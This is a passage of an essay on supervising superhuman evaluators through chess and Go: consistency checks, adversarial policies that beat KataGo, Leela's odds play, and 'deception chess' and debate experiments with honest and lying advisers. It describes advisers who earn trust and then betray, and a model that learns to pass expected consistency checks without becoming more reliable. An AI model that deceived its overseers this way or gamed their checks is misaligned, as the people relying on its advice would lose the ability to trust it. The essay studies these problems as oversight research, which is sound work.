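A consistency check works much like the cross-examination that Barnes and Christiano added to debate. One copy of the engine evaluates a position and another evaluates its mirror image, each without access to the other's result. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) treats debate and consistency checks on game-playing programs as two approaches to supervising models on questions without known answers.

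In a debate, the opponent would choose the questions, so it could run something like the genetic algorithm in private and show the judge only the pair of positions with the worst contradiction. The judge would have to verify that the positions are equivalent and that their evaluations differ, which takes a minute. The opponent would not need to know the right evaluation or where the engine went wrong. This is an advantage because an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument knows there is an error but can't locate it.

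A contradiction discredits an evaluation but doesn't establish the opposite claim. If a debater says that White is winning and the engine's evaluation drops to zero when the board is mirrored, the judge has less reason to believe White is winning but no proof that the position is a draw. The contradiction should count only if it concerns the disputed position or one close to it, because any strong engine will contradict itself on some strange board that an opponent can search for. A judge who rejected engines for that reason would have to reject Leela and rely on advisers who play much worse.

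Outside chess, people have fewer exact rules for checking consistency. When Fluri and colleagues tested language models as forecasters, they relied mostly on the laws of probability. For example, the chances that an event happens and that it doesn't must add up to 100%, and different wordings of a question must get the same answer. GPT-4, then a leading model, seriously violated the first of these rules on 10.9% of questions. It failed on 58.8% in a harder check, which compared the probabilities of two events with the probability of each given the other. Cross-examination in ordinary language can also reveal answers that seem to conflict but break no exact rule, and a person or a trusted model then has to decide whether they do conflict.

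The researchers also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the model became slightly less consistent across different wordings and did no better on the harder check. If this holds more generally, a debater could learn to pass the checks it expects without becoming more reliable elsewhere. A judge should therefore keep some questions secret until the cross-examination.

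## Playing against the evaluator to expose its errors

A judge can also look for an engine's errors by finding an opponent that beats it. Two equal engines playing out a position may miss the same moves, but an opponent trained against one engine can learn what that engine misses.

If an engine evaluates its position as a certain win, plays on and loses, at least one of its evaluations must have been wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Either the position was never won and the first evaluation was wrong, or the engine later gave the win away by overrating the move it chose or underrating a better one.

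Engines rarely claim certainty, so a single defeat usually doesn't prove an evaluation wrong. Repeated defeats are much stronger evidence. If an engine correctly put its chance of losing at 1% in each of three independent games, its chance of losing all three would be 0.01<sup>3</sup>, or one in a million.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

The clearest example comes from Go. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any human, learns and searches much as AlphaZero does.

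Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It started with a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would not learn to imitate KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use its parameters. Because an untrained program would have lost every game against the full KataGo, they started with early versions and moved on to stronger ones once their program was winning often enough.

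Their first program beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, and a game of Go ends when both players pass. The scoring rules KataGo had trained with count stones that human players would remove as dead, which put Wang and colleagues' program ahead. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, objected that KataGo would have won these games under normal scoring. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, their program lost all 1,000 test games.

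They then repeated the training against KataGo with this prohibition. The new program won without the trick, and it also beat the ordinary KataGo. The table shows its results against the ordinary version, with KataGo's search measured in visits, which correspond roughly to nodes in chess.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | KataGo's defeats |
|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
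| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and ten million visits take over an hour per move even on a fast home computer. The program that beat it used only 600 visits per move, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. But that program loses to amateurs, so it can't have beaten KataGo through better general judgment and must have found a specific weakness.

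### Certain of winning until the last moment

The program gets KataGo to build a large group in the shape of a ring and then captures the whole ring. A human player would easily see the danger. KataGo typically estimates its winning chance at more than 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. KataGo has missed either that the ring is already lost or that its own next moves will lose it. The attacking program's estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

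More search makes KataGo harder to beat but does not remove the weakness. Most of Stockfish's contradictions on mirrored boards came from its search, but KataGo's fault seems to lie in its network's learned judgment. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which closed the ring in one position. The network processed both positions similarly up to its 25th layer, after which a few of its internal signals diverged sharply. Later training against the attack changed the same signals.

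A person can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, learned it from the game records. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

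KataGo's excellent results in normal games did not reveal this weakness. Professionals and amateurs had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Once found, though, it is easy to describe. A judge who knows about the rings can distrust KataGo's evaluation whenever a large one appears and still rely on it elsewhere. A contradiction between the evaluations of two mirrored boards is much less useful for this, because it rarely shows what kind of position caused the error.

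### Defences that fail against new opponents

In December 2022, KataGo's team began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original attack, which won none of 50 games against a newer KataGo using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained their program further against the newer KataGo, it won 47% of games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

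*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was the one KataGo's team had adopted, tested after KataGo had trained for more than a year further. In the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes the board differently from KataGo's. They did this because KataGo's developer had suggested that its network judged the safety of a group by a local rule that failed for large groups. They estimate that the new program reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

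For each defence, they trained new attackers against the finished program. All results in the table are from games where the defender used 65,536 visits per move.

| Defence | Defender's defeats |
|---|---:|
| Training from positions with rings | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers won by capturing rings, although the rings differed in size and in what they enclosed. People find these differences subtle and every version about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle the versions it had trained on but not the others, much as AlphaZero learned to recognise some fortresses but not Penrose's.

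Another attacker found an unrelated weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position prevented KataGo from recapturing. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, which is still a superhuman setting, but the attack worked less well against deeper search.

Tseng and colleagues see some hope because defending against any one known attack takes little computation. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. If researchers could find attacks with less computation, they might train a program against so many that no effective attack remained. Nobody has shown this for Go, where the rules are simple and the programs are far better than people.

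### Searching for exploits in chess

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, tried a similar attack on a chess program. They wanted to estimate its exploitability, which is how much worse it does against its most dangerous opponent than a perfect player would. In symbols, this is

*v*\* − *v*(π, *b*(π))

where *v*\* is the expected score of a perfect player, π is the program's way of playing, and *b*(π) is the opponent who does best against it.

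Suppose chess is a draw with best play, so *v*\* is 0.5. If an opponent can always steer an otherwise perfect engine into one line where it gets checkmated, the engine's exploitability is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. An engine that resigns on the first move has the same exploitability. Timbers and colleagues therefore propose also asking how much training it takes to find the winning method.

Nobody can compute the most dangerous opponent for a chess engine, so the researchers trained an approximation. They built their own version of AlphaZero for chess and attacked copies saved at different stages of its training. Their attacker learned to beat the copy saved at 50,000 steps, but none saved at 100,000 steps or later. The researchers suspect that the attacker never won a game against the later copies and so had nothing to learn from.

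This is weak evidence that strong chess engines are safe from such attacks. The program under attack could beat Stockfish only up to level 5 of its adjustable strength, so it was far from superhuman. The attacking program was also poor at chess, drawing about 10% of its games even against an opponent that moved at random. Wang and colleagues had more success in Go partly because they began with much weaker versions of their target.

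Lan and colleagues tested Go and a related game called NoGo, and the two studies of KataGo covered only Go. Wang and colleagues say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and that someone should try their attack on other games. These studies don't show whether a superhuman chess engine has a weakness that would let a poor player beat it regularly. Chess engines can also be confidently wrong about a whole class of positions, called fortresses, but a player who reaches a fortress usually saves a draw rather than winning.

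### Winning from a lost position

A strong chess player can give a weaker one a fairer game by starting without a piece, which is called giving odds. Since 2024, special versions of Leela have done this on Lichess. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman announced in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they had played a million games by December 2025. Leela started without its queen in about 700,000 of them.

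The developers first used ordinary Leela networks with a setting called contempt, which makes the search assume weaker replies. This worked badly when many pieces were missing, especially bishops. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and did not account for the pawns weakened by their absence. Starting positions with missing pieces are rare in normal training, so this was another failure of learned judgment on unfamiliar positions.

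The team then trained new networks on games in which a Leela network started a piece down against a network that imitated human players. The two never swapped colours, so the new network learned to play well for one side and like a human for the other. Its search could then look for good replies that a person would probably miss. Kaufman says these versions are far better than normal engines at giving odds against programs trained on human games.

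The table gives some published results. In the games at "queen for knight", Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. The time controls show the minutes each player had for the game, plus any seconds added per move.

| Leela's handicap | Human opponent | Time control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, world no. 2 | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | Classical | Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left |
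| Queen for knight | Titled players, mostly international masters | Mostly 3 min | Leela scored over 86% in about 300 games |
| Queen for knight | Felix Xie, international master | 3 min + 1 s | Leela won 32–25 |
| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 min + 1 s | Xiong won 20–14 |

The Nakamura result comes from McShane's *Man and machine* (2025), and the interim score from the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Benjamin was IBM's grandmaster consultant for Deep Blue's match against Kasparov. The other results are in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), where Kaufman describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, won it despite losing more games than he won on his first day.

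At queen-for-knight odds with the extra second per move, Leela's results corresponded to a rating of about 2582 on the international blitz scale, around grandmaster level. The developers put its strength without a queen in 2024 at between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time control. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* plots results by the human players' ratings for a dozen larger handicaps and suggests that such figures are biased in Leela's favour.

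### Best play and practical chances

By the usual standards of chess, a player who is missing a queen for a knight has a lost position. Kaufman himself calls it "resignable". Leela still won most of these games, but this doesn't show that the evaluation was wrong. An evaluation that assumes best play means that Black, here the human, can win with the right moves, and it may be correct even if the human doesn't find them.

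The best-play value of a position can therefore differ greatly from its practical chances, meaning the expected result between two particular players. Suppose White is lost against best play and has two moves to choose from. After the first, nearly any reply wins for Black, and a human opponent wins 95% of the games and draws the rest. After the second, Black has only one winning reply and loses after any other, and the human finds it 30% of the time. White's expected scores are

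first move: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

second move: 0.70 × 1 = 0.70

A perfect player would evaluate both moves as losing and have no reason to prefer the second. It might even choose the first because it delays checkmate longer.

The blog post *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone. If the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each, always playing paper gains an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. But an opponent who notices this can switch to scissors and win every time. Leela's odds versions take a similar risk by playing moves that a strong enough opponent would punish.

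Searching longer can make this kind of play worse. Normally, Leela's search gives increasing weight to the opponent's best replies, including those a human would miss, so it favors moves that depend on a mistake less and less. In a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a reader says that an earlier version played worse once it searched beyond about 1,000 positions, because it found refutations of its best ideas. The developers now hold the predicted human replies fixed for part of the search. One of them, Kolby McGowan, writes in Kaufman's thread that the search still eventually refutes its own ideas and stops setting traps.

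Results from a position can also change while its true value stays the same. At faster time controls, Leela's results at queen for knight were more than 100 rating points better, although the starting position was the same. Xiong's results likewise improved after his first day because he got better at playing the position. When a debater claims that one side stands better, the judge should therefore ask whether this means with best play or between particular players, because each claim needs a different test.

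### What a judge can infer from the result

When an opponent repeatedly beats the evaluator from positions it evaluated as won, the judge knows that those evaluations were too high, even if the opponent is a terrible player. But the attackers chose the positions in which KataGo went wrong, so their win rates don't show how often it errs in normal games. Before rejecting a disputed evaluation, the judge should ask whether the position shares the feature that the attacker exploited. A ring of stones is easy to spot, but a weakness that nobody has described could be much harder to recognize.

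If no one has beaten the evaluator, the value of that evidence depends on who tried and how. One of the attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained against the nine-round version of KataGo stopped improving when it was winning only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Another attacker won 42% of games against the same version at 65,536 visits, so a judge who had seen only the first attempt might have wrongly concluded that enough search made KataGo safe. A failed attack is more reassuring if the same method has found weaknesses in comparable programs. Timbers and colleagues' method had not done so for strong chess engines.

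A judge who is too weak to challenge the evaluator learns almost nothing from losing to it, because Leela might beat the judge from a won position, a drawn one or one without its queen. To test the evaluation, the judge needs a second engine to play the other side. That engine must be strong enough to punish mistakes or have trained specifically against the evaluator. For this training, the evaluator has to stay unchanged and the second engine needs access to run it on positions of its choice. A company that keeps its system private could refuse both conditions.

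The judge may still recognise an error that the second engine finds. Lan and colleagues searched for Go positions in which adding one or two irrelevant stones made a program choose a losing move. They showed three amateurs a sample of these positions, together with the correct move. The amateurs could confirm every mistake the program made without search, but only 70% of those it made with search, because the rest were subtler. In NoGo, the researchers used a weaker program as the judge. It had lost all 1,000 games it played against the network being tested, but it could confirm serious mistakes by that network in positions derived from 10 of the 20 games examined.

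## Weak players advised by experts who disagree

A player too weak to test an engine's judgment can still ask experts for advice. But the experts may disagree, and some may want the player to lose. The player is then in much the same position as the judge of a debate.

### Oracles that may want the player to lose

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed an experiment with chess oracles, programs that only give advice. At the start of a game, the player randomly receives either a friendly oracle, designed to help the player win, or a deceptive one, designed to make the player lose. Both oracles play far better than the player and the opponent. The player knows the probability of getting a friendly oracle but not which kind they received.

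Suppose a player who ignores the oracle scores 50% on average, one who always follows a friendly oracle scores 90%, and one who always follows a deceptive oracle scores 20%. If *p* is the probability that the oracle is friendly, following it is worthwhile when

0.9 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*) > 0.5

which means that *p* has to be above 43%. Now suppose the player sees through a deceptive oracle in half of the games, ignores it in those games, and never mistakes a friendly oracle for a deceptive one. The average score with a deceptive oracle rises to 35%, and *p* only has to be above 27%. The better a player can judge advice, the less trustworthy an oracle has to be in order to be useful. Miller and colleagues wanted to measure this threshold. If players did best to ignore any oracle with less than a 40% chance of being friendly, they would consider this worse news for the supervision of advanced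 AI than a threshold of 20%.

They suggested training the oracles through self-play, as DeepMind trained AlphaZero, together with a program that takes their advice and another that plays against that program. The advised program would choose a move before receiving any advice, and could then only keep that move or switch to one an oracle had proposed. This would let the researchers see whether it was using the advice. People could later replace the advised program.

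A friendly oracle has to earn trust by doing something a deceptive one would not do. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player opens two of many doors, and the oracle suggests a door each time. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle points to the great prize first. The player can then trust its next suggestion, because a deceptive oracle would not give up the great prize to win the player's trust. This changes if another door hides a trap that works only when opened second and does harm that far outweighs the great prize. A deceptive oracle would then give away the prize to lead the player into the trap, so good advice no longer proves that the oracle is friendly.

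Chess is more like the game with the trap, since one bad move can lose a game after thirty good ones. But deceptive advisers also take a risk when they give good advice. As Miller and colleagues point out, the player may reach a position so strong that they need no further help.

In another version of the proposal, the player listens to friendly and deceptive oracles argue, with the deceptive ones in the majority. Nobody seems to have built these oracles, but in 2023 a group of chess players tried something similar with human advisers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, had suggested the experiment on Facebook to learn whether people can get useful work out of AI systems they can't trust.

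### A win with two lying advisers

The organiser, who goes by Zane, described the first game in *Deception Chess* (2023). The player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation scale, and his three advisers about 1500 to 1600. Zane advised him honestly, while aphyer and Adam Yedidia tried to make him lose. Alex played against Komodo 12, a Chess.com computer player that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below the opponent is expected to score about 9%, so Alex would rarely have won without help. The four discussed the moves in an online chat and used two and a half of their three hours.

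Alex won in 37 moves. When asked afterwards who had been honest, he put 70% on aphyer, one of the liars. During the game he had judged the moves themselves rather than trying to find out whom to trust. He avoided positions that looked risky and took it as a strong signal when all three advisers agreed.

Aphyer had planned to give good advice for most of the game and betray Alex near the end. This earned him Alex's trust, but Komodo made several simple mistakes from move 26 onwards, and the game was over before Aphyer could exploit that trust. Miller and colleagues had described this risk.

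At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, wanted Alex to play Qd5. The dishonest adviser aphyer privately agreed that it was the best move, so he tried to steer Alex away from it by making up a worry that the queen might get trapped there and suggesting that Zane was plotting to help Black. Alex played 21.Qd3 instead. An engine later showed that 21.Qd5 would have been a serious mistake because Black could in fact have trapped the queen.

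This could happen only because the advisers were not much better than the position required. A milder case came at move 17, when Adam suggested a pawn move that was White's first big mistake. Zane had overlooked Black's best reply, so he hardly objected. Alex's rule of trusting unanimous advice would not have protected him from an error that the honest adviser shared.

Zane, the honest adviser, also had trouble getting Alex to accept good moves. At move 30, Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame, but the move looked like a trap, and Alex chose another. Zane wondered afterwards whether he should have kept such moves to himself. A reader suggested he could have told Alex that he thought one move was best but was recommending another because the first looked suspicious.

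### A queen lost in one move

Zane organised a second game with a weaker player and stronger advisers. The table gives US Chess Federation ratings for game 1 and Chess.com ratings for game 2. Zane considered the computer players on Chess.com overrated.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, about 800–900 | Max Thibodeaux, new to chess |
| Advisers | About 1500–1600 | About 1900 |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, about 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, 1400 |
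| Time used | 2.5 of 3 hours | Just over 2 of 3 hours |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |
| Player's view of the advisers | 70% sure that a liar was honest | Identified both liars |

Conor Bekaert gave honest advice, while Blake Young and Henri Lemoine lied. Max, playing Black, was still in the game after 21 moves. His queen stood on g2 next to White's queen on f2, and his knight had just given check. White moved the king out of check, and Blake suggested taking a rook with 22...Nxa1. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max took the rook at once. White took his queen and went on to checkmate him on move 34.

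A beginner could have found the one-move refutation by asking what White's queen could capture. Max could also have exchanged queens first with 22...Qxf2 and taken the rook a move later. He played quickly because he was afraid of running out of time, but nearly an hour was left at the end. Afterwards he was sure that Blake had been lying, but he had not realised that there were two liars. When he was told, he named Henri as the second with 90% confidence. Max lost even though he judged his advisers better than Alex had, at least in hindsight.

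For most of the game, the advisers could not discuss lines beyond a move or two. Max was unfamiliar with chess notation and apparently played the wrong move twice because he misunderstood a suggestion. A reader has to picture the position after every move to follow a written line, and will misunderstand the rest if he gets the first move wrong. A beginner also doesn't know which other replies to ask about. The advisers therefore had to talk about general strategy, and Conor found it harder to justify his suggestions that way. At move 17, for example, he strongly recommended exchanging queens, but the two liars preferred a knight move and Max followed them.

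Zane thought that the limited time and the confusion about notation made the result less informative. One reader disagreed, arguing that people who take advice from advanced AI systems will also be confused and short of time, and that good advisers should anticipate their mistakes. Another replied that a player who keeps misreading the moves would lose even if every adviser were honest. Both could be right, and a few games with three honest advisers would have shown how much of Max's trouble came from the lies, but nobody tried this.

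### One position at a time

In a full game, a liar only has to deceive the player in a few critical positions and can give good advice in the rest. The player can also learn whom to trust by watching how earlier suggestions turn out, which may not be possible when the stakes are high. Richard Willis, a chess player who had followed the experiment, therefore suggested using single positions. He wanted positions in which the best move was strategic, because a player can check a short tactical combination without trusting anyone.

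In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) published two such positions and invited readers to choose a move. For each position, he wrote the arguments of two imaginary AIs, one honest and one deceptive. He thought the test would suit players rated below about 1700 on Chess.com.

In the first position, readers saw a finished debate about whether Black should exchange queens. The honest AI recommended avoiding the exchange by moving the queen to c5, and the deceptive one recommended capturing White's queen on b5. In the second position, readers could put questions to both AIs, and Willis answered for them. These are the answers of the five readers who chose a side:

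| Reader's rating | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| 2100 (US Chess Federation) | Wrong | – |
| 1900 (Chess.com) | Wrong | – |
| About 1450 (Chess.com) | Wrong | Wrong |
| About 1400 (Chess.com) | Right | Right |
| Not given | Right | – |

Three of the seven answers were right, about as many as one would expect from guessing. But the first position was a poor test, because exchanging queens also leaves Black better off, though by less. The strongest reader called part of the honest AI's case "total nonsense", although Willis believed it. The reader who gave no rating had a reason for the right answer that had little to do with the debate. To that reader, exchanging queens looked like a human's idea, and the other move looked like one that Willis had found with a computer.

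The reader rated about 1450 at first favoured the honest AI. But he noticed a strong bishop move that its analysis left out, and the line it gave instead was too long for him to check, so he switched sides. Stockfish later confirmed that the bishop move was best. The honest AI's conclusion was correct, but it lost his vote partly because its argument was weaker than it could have been. He wrote that once a line was three or more moves long, he couldn't spot traps and had to choose whichever AI was more persuasive.

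### The question nobody asked

The same reader questioned both AIs about the second position at length. The honest AI recommended protecting a pawn with h3, and the deceptive AI recommended the more aggressive h4. He bluffed to test them, saying he trusted neither and would play one of two other moves. He then chose h4, estimating a 75% chance that the AI recommending it was honest. An engine evaluated h3 at +2 for White, h4 at −2 and the two bluff moves at 0, so he would have done better to ignore both AIs and play either bluff move than to follow the deceptive AI.

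The deceptive AI had defended h4 with a combination that wins a rook for a bishop or knight. The reader accepted that this was good for White and spent his questions on other replies. But the honest AI had mentioned almost the same combination in its answer about the bluff moves. It said White would win material but Black would stand slightly better, because Black's knight would be very strong and White's rooks would have little to do. To use this clue, the reader would have had to notice the similarity and then decide whether an active knight could outweigh the extra material. Even after seeing Stockfish's analysis, he could not understand why Black was winning six moves later.

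Willis thought asking the honest AI about this combination would have revealed the disagreement, but he did not know which side the reader would then have believed. The AIs answered only the questions they were asked and did not respond to each other. In the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, the opponent would have attacked the combination without waiting for the judge to ask. The reader's failure is therefore stronger evidence against letting a weak judge lead the questioning than against debate.

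Willis also found it hard to write persuasive arguments. Long lines confused his readers, but leaving moves out made them suspicious. He could have relied on general principles instead, but he suspected both sides could do that equally well.

Zane planned a larger, similar test. In *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, he asked for positions with one clearly best move, ideally one that decides the game, which advisers rated around 2000 could almost always find but weaker players could not. Such positions would have corrected the main fault of Willis's first position, but Zane later wrote that he had never got beyond organising two games. Chris Land proposed a similar game in which players discuss moves in a position and then see a hidden "perfect" answer. He observed that when the opponent is strong enough, almost any human advice looks deceptive, even if the adviser means well.

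### Judging moves and finding them

Alex thought his win showed that judging a move is much easier than finding one. His advisers often suggested good moves he would not have considered, and once he saw them, he could tell they were better than his own. If this holds generally, people could supervise systems that are better than them at finding answers.

A reader of the second game drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if the gap in ability is wide enough, the judge can follow only general principles. Both advisers can appeal to these, with advice such as "exchange pieces when you are ahead" or "attack before your opponent is ready", but the right move depends on details of the position that the judge cannot see.

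These two claims are compatible, because judging a move can be easier than finding one and still be too hard. Before he read the debate, Willis's reader preferred a knight move in the first position. Both AIs suggested moves that were probably better, so their advice helped him even though he trusted the wrong AI. In the second position, the wrong choice left White worse off by the equivalent of four pawns.

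Judging also has to succeed more than once. Suppose the liars attack in four critical positions and the player chooses correctly 80% of the time. If one mistake loses the game, the player survives all four with a probability of

0.8<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.41

and with ten such positions, the probability falls to 11%. Zane had a similar worry, since real AI systems might have many more chances to deceive people than his advisers had in one game.

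The two games differed in too many ways to measure how judging gets harder as the gap widens. The second player was much weaker than the first, but he also had different advisers, a different opponent and trouble with the notation. The liars had no training in deception, and aphyer thought he had played his part too badly to show much about a superhuman AI. An engine strong enough to give good advice in every position would not have recommended 21.Qd5, but a liar that strong would not have saved Alex from the move.

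The decisive mistake in game 2 was also a poor example of the problem intuition causes for debate, because anyone who looked could see that Max was about to lose his queen. Willis's second position is a much better example.

### Rival advisers outside chess

A much larger experiment tested judges on claims about science and technology. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten topics that few people know well and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 debated every pair, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

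The researchers recruited 507 participants online for the human part of the study. Participants said which statement they believed before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In a comparison group, participants heard from a single model that argued for one of the two statements, true or false, and they could question the model. This setup, called consultancy, resembles Miller and colleagues' first version, in which the player has only one oracle.

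| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---:|---:|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, in groups that discussed it afterwards | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The second figure in the row for groups is from before the discussion, which changed almost nothing. The votes come from a second analysis of the same judgments and count groups, not individuals. Only the gains from ordinary debate and the two kinds of vote were statistically significant.

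Ordinary debate raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the gain is partly due to the low starting point. Tossing a coin after the debate would have raised accuracy to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 53 were right at the end, which would give the final figure a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. The result is good evidence that debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it made people reliable judges.

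Confidence was somewhat informative. Among participants who were at least 75% confident after reading a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61.3% of all participants in the same analysis. Willis's reader was also 75% confident but was wrong, as should happen in one case in four if confidence is well calibrated.

Carro and colleagues also used weaker language models as judges, with mixed results. When they gave these judges no prior belief, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that could be due to chance.

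The researchers then gave some models in groups of three a true belief about a debate's topic and others a false one, and let each group discuss the debate. When all three were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were right but in the minority gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while judges who were wrong and in the minority switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. In groups of different models, minority judges switched more often when they were wrong than when they were right. The difference between the two kinds of group was clear with seven judges but not statistically significant with three. Advisers or judges with the same background may therefore add less than one would expect from their number, much as two copies of one engine can miss the same move.

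This study is encouraging for debate in general, but it doesn't test the kind of knowledge that makes chess evaluations hard to debate. The claims were about facts that a debater could support in a few sentences, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the questions required subject knowledge but no long chain of reasoning. A participant who has never heard of a technology can still understand an argument about whether it exists, but a beginner can't assess the claim that Black's knight outweighs White's extra material. Carro and colleagues also wrote the claims themselves and didn't have experts verify them.

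### Engines as advisers

No published experiment appears to have given a weak human player rival advisers who were superhuman engines or used them. Zane banned computers from his games because he wanted the advisers to report their own reasoning. A strong player who had offered to take part pointed out that engines would let liars set much deeper traps but would also help the honest adviser find refutations. He was unsure which side would gain more.

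Another commenter proposed starting with an experiment without deception. A person would play games with advice from two engines of different strengths, without knowing which was stronger. In one version, the person would see only each engine's recommended move and evaluation. In a second, they would also see the lines of play behind these, and in a third, they could use both engines freely. The results would show how well people can recognise the better adviser and how much the extra information helps. The commenter also wondered whether people might prefer the weaker engine because its choices are closer to their own. Nobody seems to have run this experiment either, although it needs little more than a home computer and a lot of time.

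Zane later suggested automating the whole game, with language models as the player and the advisers, each with access to a chess engine of suitable strength. This would make it possible to play thousands of games and vary only the gap in ability. But the advisers would face a problem that Zane had raised when he ruled out computers. An adviser can often explain an engine's tactical move by searching further, but has to guess at the reason for many of its other moves. Even an honest adviser would then have to build an argument after the fact, like the honest debater in Barnes and Christiano's account of intuition.

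## Turning engine judgments into concepts and written reasons

If advisers have to guess at an engine's reasons, those reasons may be impossible to put into words, or nobody may have found the words yet. Researchers have looked for chess ideas inside AlphaZero's neural network, and in 2026 several groups used language models to turn engine judgments into written explanations. If this worked well enough, debaters could support an evaluation with arguments that a judge can follow.

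Such explanations can fail in three ways. Their claims may be false, they may be true but do little to support the verdict, or they may be unfaithful, meaning that they aren't why the engine reached the verdict. An explanation can fail in only one of these ways. For example, Fritz 13 put Black almost 32 pawns ahead in Penrose's drawn fortress, and one could explain this by listing Black's extra queen, rooks and bishops. The list is true and probably faithful, because engines give material a lot of weight. But it doesn't support the verdict, since those pieces can't break through.

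A judge settling a single dispute doesn't need an explanation that matches the engine's reasoning, because an argument can be sound even if the engine never used it. But to learn where else the engine might go wrong, the judge needs its actual reasons.

Few studies test any of this. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) classified 84 studies from 2023 to 2026 that use chess to investigate reasoning. Nine dealt with explanation, six tested whether explanations were correct or useful, and five tested whether they were faithful.

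### Finding concepts in AlphaZero's network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human concepts correspond closely to patterns in the network's internal signals, even though AlphaZero never saw a human game. Press and Golubev give material advantage and having both bishops as examples. They add that most of the patterns McGrath and colleagues found without human labels in the later layers remain uninterpreted.

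*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. It assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's signals. This direction is a list *v* of 16,384 weights, most of them zero. For any position, the layer the paper mainly studies produces a list *z* of 16,384 numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives *v* · *z*, which measures how strongly the concept is present.

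To find the weights, the researchers compared the line that AlphaZero's search chose with a line that it rejected. Let *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> be the network's numbers after *t* moves of the chosen line and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> those after *t* moves of the rejected one. They looked for the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their absolute values, for which

*v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> for every *t*

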